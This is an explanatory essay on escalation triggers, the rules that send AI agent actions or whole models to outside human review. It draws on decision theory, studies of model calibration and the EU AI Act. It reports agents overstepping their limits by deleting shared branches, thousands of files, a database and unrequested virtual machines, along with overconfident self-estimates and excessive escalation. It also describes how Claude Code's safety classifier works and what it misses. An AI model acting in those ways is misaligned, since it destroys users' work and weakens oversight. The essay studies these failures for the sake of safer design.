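# Deciding in advance which AI decisions must go to outside human review

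## What an escalation trigger is and how it can fail

An escalation trigger is a rule, written in advance, that requires a decision by or about an AI system to go to a person outside the system, either before it takes effect or soon afterwards. Companies write these rules for AI agents, which take actions such as running commands or sending messages. Legislators write them for whole classes of decisions, and AI developers write them for the release of new models. Hospitals have long had similar rules for sending difficult patient cases to an ethics committee.

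Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a simple example. A user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Local branches are on the user's own machine, and remote branches are on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

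The command would have stopped for review under a rule that the agent must show the user a list and wait for an answer before deleting any branch on a shared server that it did not create. The agent could have applied this rule without guessing what the user meant. In a similar case, a developer writing for Mergify describes an agent that force-deleted uncommitted work after a request to "clean up unused worktrees" (extra working copies of a repository). The developer remarks that a human colleague would have shown the list first, and that nobody would think to ask for such an obvious step.

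Other accidents have come closer to serious harm. Karakun (2026) describes an agent that deleted 151 files from one main branch and 723 from another during routine maintenance. The agent restored the files, but one of the deletions had already triggered a deployment to the live website, which was unharmed only because the build happened to fail. Karakun no longer lets agents push changes to main. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised an agent to delete three named virtual machines. When the agent could not find them, it wiped three others without asking, possibly destroying unsaved work. OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions. That reduces the number of cases a trigger has to catch, but it does not determine which cases those are.

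### The five parts of a trigger

A complete trigger specifies what gets escalated, under what condition, who judges whether the condition holds, who reviews the case, and what happens during the wait. The sample rule about branches specifies all of these except who judges whether a branch is shared and whether the agent created it. If the agent judges this itself, the rule may fail when it is needed, because Anthropic lists mistakenly believing a branch is its own as a common honest mistake for an agent.

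An escalation trigger can apply to a single command, a class of decisions or a whole model. The recruitment software company X0PA applies one to a class of decisions, leaving shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters whatever its agents recommend, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator. For whole models, Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains the "if-then commitment", under which a developer that finds a specified dangerous ability in a model must have specified safeguards in place before deploying it. An agent may meet a trigger for single commands many times an hour, but a developer meets a trigger for whole models only when it has a new model to assess.

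For the condition, IMDA suggests four kinds: high stakes, irreversibility, behaviour out of the ordinary for that agent, and limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum purchase. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines several conditions in one formula:

escalate if *p* < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost > *B*

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the action will succeed, τ is the lowest acceptable probability, and *B* is the amount the agent may spend alone. Any one of the three conditions is enough to trigger escalation. In the branch case, an agent that is confident but wrong passes the test on *p*, so only the clause on irreversible actions stops it. Conditions can also count events. One test rule in *SCOPE*, a 2026 paper on turning written policies into checkable programs, sends a customer to a human agent once the customer has raised the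 same unresolved request three times.

The judge of whether the condition holds can be a person, the agent, a fixed text pattern or a classifier, which is a second model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. A pattern is predictable, but it checks only the command's wording. Anthropic lets users require a prompt before every command that begins with "git push", which sends changes to a shared server, but warns that the rule misses the same push written with an extra option in the middle. A classifier can also consider the command's effect. The one in Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive explanation cannot sway it. Its judgment also depends on the other information it receives. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now receives the current state of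 the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes the strictest approach to waiting for review, defining escalation as suspending the agent until a higher authority responds. IMDA adds that the action should be denied by default if nobody can be reached. Claude Code is less strict. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route and continues, and the user is brought in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present when either limit is reached, the process ends. When the trigger applies to a whole model, the developer may have to wait until the safeguards exist before deploying or even storing it.

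### Degrees of outsideness

An outside reviewer is a person who can change the AI system's decision. A second AI agent does not qualify, although some designs let one act as the higher authority. Human reviewers fall into four broad groups, from nearest to most distant: the user, staff of the organisation that deploys the system, staff of the company that developed it, and an independent body such as a regulator or an ethics committee.

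The user is the nearest reviewer and knows best what the request meant. But a user who wants a repository tidied may not own the branches, and can approve deleting a colleague's work. Some firms have adjusted for this. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro describes a prototype that approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a human through the company's chat system. At the healthcare company Garner Health, a platform manager configured Claude Code never to approve messages to other people on its own.

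More distant reviewers also protect against insiders' desire for the answer to be yes. *Principles for the AGI Race* argues that people with vast money or power at stake should not make risky decisions alone, and neither should people who have spent years building something and making it safe, because they struggle to think critically about its dangers. On that view, a developer's own safety staff are not distant enough to approve a dangerous release. Carnegie Endowment describes one remedy, a testing team, possibly from outside the company, that certifies the safeguards only if it has tried and failed to break them. But more distant reviewers know less about the work and take longer to decide. An independent body would need to learn what the old branches were for before it could say anything useful about deleting them, and by then the developers could have sorted them by hand.

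### Why people write the rule beforehand

People under pressure are badly placed to decide whether to ask for help. Airlines, for example, set limits for a stable landing approach, such as a maximum rate of descent, and require crews that exceed them to "go around", which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around in only about 3% of those.

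These numbers do not prove that pressure is the cause, and crews may carry on partly because most such landings end safely. But they do show how poorly people on the spot apply even a clear standard to themselves. Having a written rule meant crews did not need to invent a standard during the descent, but it was not enough, because the pilots who wanted to land still decided whether to obey it.

An AI agent may act too quickly for anyone to decide whether its action needs review. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports on an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how a company lost its whole database in nine seconds on a hosting service that did not require confirmation for the deletion. The host later restored the data. The agent's own doubt is also an unreliable trigger. In the incidents Anthropic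 calls overeager, the agent is pursuing the user's goal and its action looks like ordinary problem-solving, so the misreading that leads it to issue a bad command also leaves it with no reason to ask about it.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion from the supervisor's side in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a research leader. If she approves every reply, she might as well write them herself. If she looks only at overall patterns, she finds a breach of confidence after it has happened. They propose that she set the agent's rules and escalation conditions before it starts, inspect the results and revise the rules for the next round. They note that a human assistant would pick up much of this from training and conversation, but an agent needs it spelled out.

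No rule covers every case. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that Anthropic uses to shape its models' behaviour, says that clear rules make violations easy to spot and do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. It also warns that rules lead to poor outcomes when people apply them rigidly in situations they do not fit, and for most purposes it favours judgment. Its exceptions include cases where errors would have severe consequences or where individual judgment may be unreliable. Deleting shared work plausibly meets both conditions, while renaming a file meets neither. Broader wording, such as "any action that destroys other people's work", covers more unforeseen cases than a list of commands, but it shifts the difficulty from the rule's author to whoever must interpret it.

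### Two kinds of error

A trigger can fail by escalating a case that did not need review, which is over-triggering, or by letting through a case that did, which is under-triggering. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the trigger escalates or blocks. The miss rate is the share of cases needing review that it lets through. Developers test for both kinds of failure. For example, OpenAI checks whether its coding models destroy a user's protected changes, and separately whether they ask for permission when the task is clear and no policy requires them to ask.

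The number of missed cases and false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that need review. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and a trigger flags 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Needed review (10) | Did not need review (9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalated (about 509)** | 9 correct referrals | about 500 cases of over-triggering |
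| **Not escalated (about 9,491)** | 1 case of under-triggering | about 9,490 correctly left alone |

Only about one in 57 referrals involves a dangerous action, even though the trigger is right about 95% of the time, because dangerous actions are so rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the same trigger would produce 900 correct referrals and 450 false alarms, so two in three referrals would be correct. A reviewer who sees 56 harmless requests for each dangerous one may well start approving by habit.

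In the table, every referral of a dangerous case counts as a success, but a late referral can be a partial miss. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the online retailer Alibaba, found that human staff could often make up for the AI system's technical limits but were much less effective once a customer had become upset. Staff who stepped in before the automatic trigger did better, but they did so in different chats, so the comparison only suggests that stepping in earlier helped.

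Making a trigger more sensitive reduces misses but raises more false alarms. A trigger can avoid all misses by escalating everything, or all false alarms by escalating nothing. Anthropic published error rates for two settings between these extremes, both from Claude Code's classifier, which uses a fast filter biased towards blocking and a slower stage that rechecks whatever the filter flagged. The following table applies both sets of error rates, and those of the worked example, to the same 10,000 actions.

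| Setting | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions caught, of 10 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | about 849 | 9.3 | 1.1% |
| Worked example | 5% | 10% | about 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | about 40 | 8.3 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms but misses one more dangerous action. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does compared with the burden of a review. The miss rates are also based on only 52 real incidents, so they could be fairly inaccurate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite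 the shared history.

There are five main ways to set an escalation trigger. First, a system can escalate whenever the expected harm from an error outweighs the burden of a review. Second, legislators can list the decisions that need human involvement and attach duties to each class of use. Third, AI developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs new safeguards or review. Fourth, makers and users of agents require a person's approval before particular actions, such as payments or deletions. Fifth, hospital ethics services use referral rules that name the kinds of case clinicians should bring to an ethics committee or ethicist.

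## Escalating when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of review

To a decision theorist, any fixed list of cases for escalation is a rough substitute for comparing the expected cost of an error with the cost of review. A rule that an agent must ask before deleting a shared branch is sensible because such deletions sometimes go wrong and do serious damage, while answering the question takes the user a minute. But the rule also stops an agent that has excellent evidence the branch is no longer in use, and it doesn't cover riskier actions that nobody thought to list. An agent that could make the comparison case by case would avoid both mistakes.

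*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) applied this calculation to pattern recognition, describing the best rule for when a system should decline to classify an input. If an error costs 1 unit and declining costs *c*, the system should answer only when its confidence exceeds 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where confidence must exceed 80%. Confidence levels of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so the system only has to determine whether a case is above or below the threshold.

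### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an agent's proposed action is right with probability *p*. A wrong action costs *W*, a review costs *R*, and a right action costs nothing. Acting without review has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*. If the reviewer always gets the answer right, escalating costs *R*. Escalation is therefore cheaper when *R* < (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to:

escalate if *p* < 1 − *R*/*W*

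The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* compares *p* with a threshold τ, and this calculation gives τ, which depends only on the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. If a review costs $20 and an error costs $400, τ is 1 − 20/400, or 95%.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer decides the case afresh and is wrong 3% of the time, escalating costs the $20 fee plus 3% of $400, or $32, and the threshold falls to 92%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives the general formula for the threshold as the reviewer's accuracy minus *R*/*W* (here 97% − 5%).

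| Agent's chance of being right | Expected cost of acting | Perfect reviewer ($20) | Reviewer wrong 3% of the time ($32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | $12 | act | act |
| 94% | $24 | escalate | act |
| 90% | $40 | escalate | escalate |

The result depends on what the reviewer does. Suppose the reviewer checks the agent's proposal instead of deciding from scratch, catches 97% of its errors and never overturns a correct proposal. An error then gets through only if the agent makes it and the reviewer misses it, and the threshold goes back up to almost 95%.

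Now suppose the agent is overconfident by 10 points, and reports 95% on a case where its real chance of being right is 85%. Since 95% is above the 92% threshold, it acts. The expected cost is $60, against $32 for escalating, so the overconfidence adds $28 to the expected cost. In effect, the bias has lowered the threshold to an 82% real chance of being right. An agent that was underconfident by the same amount would never report more than 90%, so it would escalate everything.

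DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. Shaikh shows that, at the threshold where acting and escalating cost the same, the average loss per decision cannot exceed the cost of an error multiplied by the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. That limit is $40 in this example.

### Whether review would help

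Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every refusal, regardless of who handles the case next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that the decision to refer should also depend on the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses, an approach they called learning to defer. In one of their examples, a model is poor at detecting melanoma that lacks pigment, but the doctor who would take over is even worse at it. The model should then make the prediction itself, even when its confidence is low.

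Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the model and the referral rule together, so that the model can concentrate on cases the expert handles badly. If all errors are equally serious and expert review costs nothing, their rule refers a case whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that when review has a cost, the system should defer only if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than that cost.

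In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed an agent's work on simulated household tasks up to a chosen point, then separately tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, so a trigger based only on predicted risk cannot distinguish these cases. Correcting the agent's confidence scores to match its real success rate did not improve the decisions, because it left the cases ranked in the same order.

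The researchers then trained a controller on the outcomes of the different options. On 300 new tasks, it handed over to a stronger model 35% of the time, and 45% of the tasks succeeded. A controller that responded only to predicted failure handed over more often (48%), and fewer tasks succeeded (37%). The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems.

Zhang and colleagues' result is a serious objection to triggers that fire on low confidence alone. It is less of a problem for the decision theorist, who can reply that the calculation always required two estimates and that most systems make only one. But the other estimate requires data on what would have happened under each option. A developer can get this data by replaying a simulated task, but not for real actions that can't be replayed, such as deleting a customer's files.

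### Where language models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models escalate as the formula recommends. They ran eight models, two from each of four families, on four sets of recorded decisions. The models had to predict whether hotel guests would keep their bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. As a side check, they added a fifth set about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, and the models escalated between 68% and 100% of those dilemmas.

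Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and usually a hint, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700, and predicted the outcome. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. The hint indicated how accurate a prediction was likely to be, so the researchers could compare escalation rates at different accuracy levels. They fitted a line to the results and defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

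The last column below applies the formula in reverse to show how many times more costly than a review an error would have to be for the model's threshold to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost ÷ review cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
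| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were certain to be right. The researchers had not told the models how bad an error was compared with a review, so most of these thresholds would be right for some organisation, but nobody chose them. If a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions, its system would go from behaving as if an error were 11 times as bad as a review to behaving as if it were about twice as bad. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

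To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint and found which hinted accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The measure is indirect, since removing the hint might change a model's caution as well as its confidence. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but that average hid errors in individual conditions that ranged from 38 points too low (on loans) to 27 points too high (on toxic comments).

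DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so a model should escalate when its answer is less than 75% likely to be correct. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lower expected cost.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
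| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the costs helped only when it was also allowed to reason about them. Fine-tuning it on worked answers helped more. These answers took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. After fine-tuning, Qwen made the right choice almost every time at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on the film ratings left out of the training.

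When the researchers removed the hint, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up its probability of being right, usually between 75% and 85%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact probability matters most, its accuracy was only 48% to 68%. The training had taught the model to use a probability it was given but not to estimate one itself, and agents at work are seldom told how likely they are to be right.

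Other studies have tested models that must supply the probability themselves, using abstention in place of escalation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a correct answer and nothing for abstaining, and took away up to 100 points for an error. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never abstained, even on very hard questions. When the researchers applied the right threshold to the confidence each model had reported, all ten models in their main comparison scored better but still below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

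Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models responded to the wording of an instruction but hardly at all to the confidence threshold it set. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% then lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Confidence has some influence on other models. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%, without being told to, and abstained more when its instructions set a higher threshold.

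These results are a reason to have ordinary software make the comparison, with the model supplying only the estimate. When Moon did this, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%. With a fixed comparison, a stricter threshold never lets more cases through, but the estimate itself may still be inaccurate.

### A threshold that moves as the work proceeds

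A long task gives an agent many chances to escalate. Shaikh models a junior AI system that updates its estimate of success at every step and can hand the task to a senior one. The senior is a stronger model, so it would not count as an outside reviewer, but the same mathematics could apply to a person. In the simplest version, the threshold at step *t* is:

*q* − *R*/*W* + (*T* − *t*) × *k*/*W*

Here *q* is the senior's accuracy, *T* is the total number of steps and *k* is the cost of each further step by the junior. Early in the task, many steps remain, so handing over saves more and the threshold is higher. By the last step the extra term disappears, leaving the formula that gave 92% in the earlier example.

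This simple version ignores what the junior might learn by carrying on. In Shaikh's simulation, it handed over 62% of cases at the first step and 68% in total, and got 93% of answers right. A second version, which looked ahead, handed over 40% in total and got 96% right. It kept the threshold below 10% for nearly the whole task, because each further step took little effort and brought new evidence, and raised it to 75% only at the end.

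However, the simulation counts only wrong final answers as errors, and an agent that deletes files can do damage partway through a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that timely deferral is more valuable when early errors are irreversible. For such an agent, waiting for more evidence does little harm only until the first step it cannot undo.

Shaikh also tried the method on 257 programming tasks with two real coding models, using a fixed threshold instead of a moving one. The junior model alone solved 62% of the tasks. When it handed over as soon as its estimated chance of success fell below 50%, it gave 37% of the tasks to the senior model, on average less than a third of the way through. Together the two models solved 75% of the tasks and generated about as much text as the junior would have alone. Handing over could not fix every failure, because the senior also failed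 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed.

### Unknown costs

Few organisations know what an error costs them, but a rough figure is often enough. If a review costs $20 and an error costs between $200 and $2,000, the threshold for skipping review is between 90% and 99% confidence. A case at 80% should go to a reviewer and a case at 99.5% should not, wherever in that range the error cost falls. Only cases between 90% and 99% need a better estimate of the cost.

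Some organisations estimate both costs in money. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content moderation system in which the cost of a review is the reviewer's time multiplied by hourly pay, and the cost of an error is the revenue the company would lose as dissatisfied customers left. This allows the two costs to be compared, but it leaves out the harm a bad moderation decision does to people who remain customers or never were customers.

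Other methods don't require an organisation to state the cost of an error. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a system for business workflows that starts with a target reliability and picks the cheapest threshold that beats it by five percentage points on trial data. It uses this margin because a threshold that only just meets the target in trials tends to miss it on new cases. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits the share of cases that the system may reject. These methods still imply a cost of errors relative to reviews. An organisation that settles on a 95% threshold, for whatever reason, is behaving as if an error were 20 times as costly as a perfect review, and it might want to check whether it believes that.

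Whether a case is worth escalating can also change from hour to hour, depending on the expert's workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that each case sent to a busy expert delays the others in the queue.

### Rare disasters

A very large loss can dominate the expected cost even if it is very unlikely. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of causing a $100 mistake and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 million one. The ordinary mistake adds $4 to the expected cost and the disaster adds $100, so a $20 review is worth it. If the chance of disaster is really 1 in a million, the total falls to $14 and the agent should go ahead without review. An agent would have to take the action hundreds of thousands of times before its record could show which probability was right.

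The decision theorist can reply that the organisation doesn't need the exact figure. It can use the highest estimate it finds credible and escalate if that exceeds the price of review. For an action where any error would cost $10 million, a $20 check by a perfect reviewer is worth having unless the agent is at least 99.9998% reliable, which no one could verify. The organisation would therefore escalate every such action, which explains why so many fixed lists include irreversible ones.

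This works well for a small class of obviously dangerous actions but less well for ordinary ones, because a person with enough imagination can connect almost any command to a disaster. Someone then has to decide which disasters are credible, and the formula doesn't help with that.

### Decisions about rights

For some decisions, average cost seems to be the wrong measure. For example, a lender might use an AI system whose loan rejections are right 95% of the time. If a wrongful rejection costs the applicant $300 and a review costs $20, the expected cost of an error is $15 per rejection, so under the formula, no rejections are reviewed. The system meets the formula's standard even though one in 20 rejected applicants unfairly loses a loan and gets no hearing.

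Assigning a higher cost to a wrongful rejection would change this result but would not answer the objection, because a high enough review cost could always outweigh it again. A better reply treats the right to a review as a constraint. The lender reviews every case in which the applicant has that right and uses the calculation for the rest. This limits the role of expected cost, since something else must determine which cases carry the right, and legislators usually do that with a list.

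The cost approach is still useful here because it takes into account how good the reviewer is. A person guaranteed a hearing before a prejudiced reviewer may end up worse off than if the machine's decision had stood. Madras and colleagues point out that if a doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should probably refer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor. They also add a penalty for unequal error rates between groups to the model's training.

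### Systems that estimate their own reliability

The most damaging objection is that *p* often comes from the system whose decision is in question. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked the same models how likely the finished work was to be correct. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate but achieved 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Confidence fell during the work about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop did little to identify errors.

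Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT, a simple statistical correction based on past results worked much better, but such a correction cannot make the estimates more informative. GPT's estimates ranked a successful piece of work above a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After correction, most of them would be close to 35%, and a 92% threshold would send every piece of work to a person.

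Confident errors also make a trigger escalate fewer cases when it should escalate more. In Shaikh's simulation, when 30% of the junior's failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95% to 86% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. Shaikh concludes that developers should improve the estimate before they refine the threshold.

The obvious remedy is to estimate *p* from outside the agent, for example from its record on cases of the same type. A developer can also set separate thresholds for different types of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* recommends this because Chow's single threshold is no longer the best choice when the probability estimates contain errors. When there is little record, the method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's reliability. It refers more cases to the expert at first, partly because the system learns from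 the expert's answers whether the model was right.

A record of past performance helps least with unfamiliar work. Moon used one set of trivia questions to correct the models' estimates, then applied the same correction to another set. At the 75% threshold, the result was worse than abstaining on every question. A developer who relies on past performance therefore also needs a way to notice when a task is unfamiliar.

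An organisation can also do the calculation in advance and give the agent only the resulting rule. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) offers some support for this. Pochampally showed ten models pairs of cases in which one feature changed, such as how much was at stake. When the stakes were higher, the share of cases in which a model acted without asking fell by 0 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model, although some of the pairs also differed in other ways. When three of the models received explicit written policies, they made the correct decision at least 97% of the time. A written rule is less precise than a calculation for each case, but the agent no longer has to judge its own reliability, and the people who wrote the rule can revise it when the costs change.

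## Listing in law the decisions that need a human

Lawmakers who list decisions for human review think about people like the wrongly rejected loan applicant, and hold that her claim to a review depends on what she could lose, such as a home, a job or medical treatment. A more accurate system would leave fewer people with a grievance, but it would not weaken any one person's claim. A reviewer can also hear facts missing from the data, such as that she missed two payments because she was in hospital.

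Putting the list in a public law also has practical advantages. Under the cost approach, the threshold is set in a company's software, where applicants cannot see it, and a regulator would have to dispute the company's own estimates of what errors and reviews cost to challenge it. If a law requires a person to make a certain decision, applicants can find that out before they apply, competing firms face the same requirement, and a court only has to determine whether a person made the decision.

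Legislators still weigh costs, but only once for each class of decisions. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) attributes the EU's risk tiers to an abstract assessment by the legislator and the European Commission, the EU's executive. Companies then have to work out which tier their own systems belong in.

### How a use becomes high-risk

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems into tiers. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. The duty to provide for human oversight applies to the high-risk tier.

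The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes into the high-risk tier. The first covers AI systems that are products already regulated by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. These systems are high-risk if the product needs a safety assessment by an independent body before sale.

The second route is a list of uses, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces in full. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the uses named within each area count. In education, these include deciding who gets a place and detecting cheating in tests. In essential services, they include scoring a person's creditworthiness, pricing health insurance and ranking emergency calls.

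Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose for which the provider (the company that develops it) intends it, and the provider must settle this before putting the system on the market. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that a provider cannot leave the high-risk tier simply by requiring a human to be involved. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the tier, so providing it does not exempt a system.

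Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list, on the grounds that they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system is exempt if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples below come from the draft guidelines.

| Exempt task | Example that qualifies | What would lose the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
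| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished text | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting departures from past decisions | Comparing officials' completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Showing a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on the case |

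None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their finances, health or performance at work. For example, the Commission describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. The tool might qualify under the third condition, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and stays in the high-risk tier.

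The Commission also tries to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. It treats several components that together influence a decision about a person as one system, and it applies the same principle to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must document their reasoning, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. Registration at least lets regulators find the systems that providers have declared exempt. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* reports that legislators confirmed this duty when they revised the Act in 2026.

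### What Article 14 requires

It would be easy to assume that a person must approve each decision a high-risk system makes. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in its current form, mostly requires something weaker. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
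- stay aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation
- stop the system safely

The Act qualifies all of these with the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". A separate article requires the deployer (the organisation using the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires those people to look at any particular decision. A bank might process 10,000 loan applications with one trained employee watching for anomalies and able to halt the system. Whether that was enough to comply would depend on how a regulator interpreted the requirement that oversight be "commensurate with the risks".

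Article 14 specifies a reviewer, usually on the deployer's staff, and gives that person power to change the outcome. It omits two of the five parts of a complete trigger: the condition that sends a case to the reviewer and what happens while the case awaits review.

Only one paragraph of the article supplies both, and it concerns remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match, or base any decision on it, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If a camera system at a stadium matched a spectator to a list of banned fans, staff could not eject him because of the match alone.

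The check may not be independent, because the two people can come from the same organisation and one of them can be the person operating the system, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The requirement also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception can remove the article's strictest human check in the settings where a false match might lead to an arrest.

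### The new dates and the draft guidance

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Obligations for the listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

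The Commission had proposed treating these as the latest possible dates, with an earlier start if the standards were ready. Pinsent Masons reports that legislators chose fixed dates, hoping to make the rules clearer and more predictable. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a listed system already on the market before December 2027 will face the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

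The amendment also narrowed the first route into the high-risk tier. Under the new wording, software used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidance on classification, with examples. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that even the final guidelines will not be binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

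### Other ways to write the list

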